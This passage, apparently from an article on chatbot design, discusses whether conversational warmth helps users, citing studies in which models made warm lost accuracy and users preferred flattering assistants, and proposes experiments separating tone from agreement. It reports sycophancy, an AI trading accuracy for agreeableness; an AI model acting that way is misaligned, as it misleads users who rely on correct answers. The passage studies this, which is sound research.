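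Conversation makes a system easy to use because people can ask for something in their own words and correct a misunderstanding as they would with a colleague, without learning commands or searching through menus. This benefit depends mainly on how well the system handles ordinary language, so a chatbot can provide it without a human name, expressions of sympathy or any suggestion that it has feelings.

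Those other features may still help when people use a reliable system too little, as Pak and colleagues argued. An accurate assistant that seems disrespectful may also lose users to a more flattering competitor. In Naveed and Fain's study, however, switching would have made little difference to users' work on a simple task. When 198 other people used the four versions to get feedback on emails, the quality of their final drafts did not differ significantly between versions.

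Developers may be able to make models warm without adding errors. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist might provide, though they did not test this. They found a smaller and less consistent loss of accuracy when they made models warm through instructions alone, which suggests that the loss depends partly on the method.

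Whether users would accept such a model depends on why they disliked the objective assistant. A friendlier tone could make accurate corrections more acceptable if the assistant's manner put them off, but it would help much less if they disliked being contradicted. Researchers could separate these explanations by varying tone and agreement independently on questions with known answers, and recording how often people follow both right and wrong answers.
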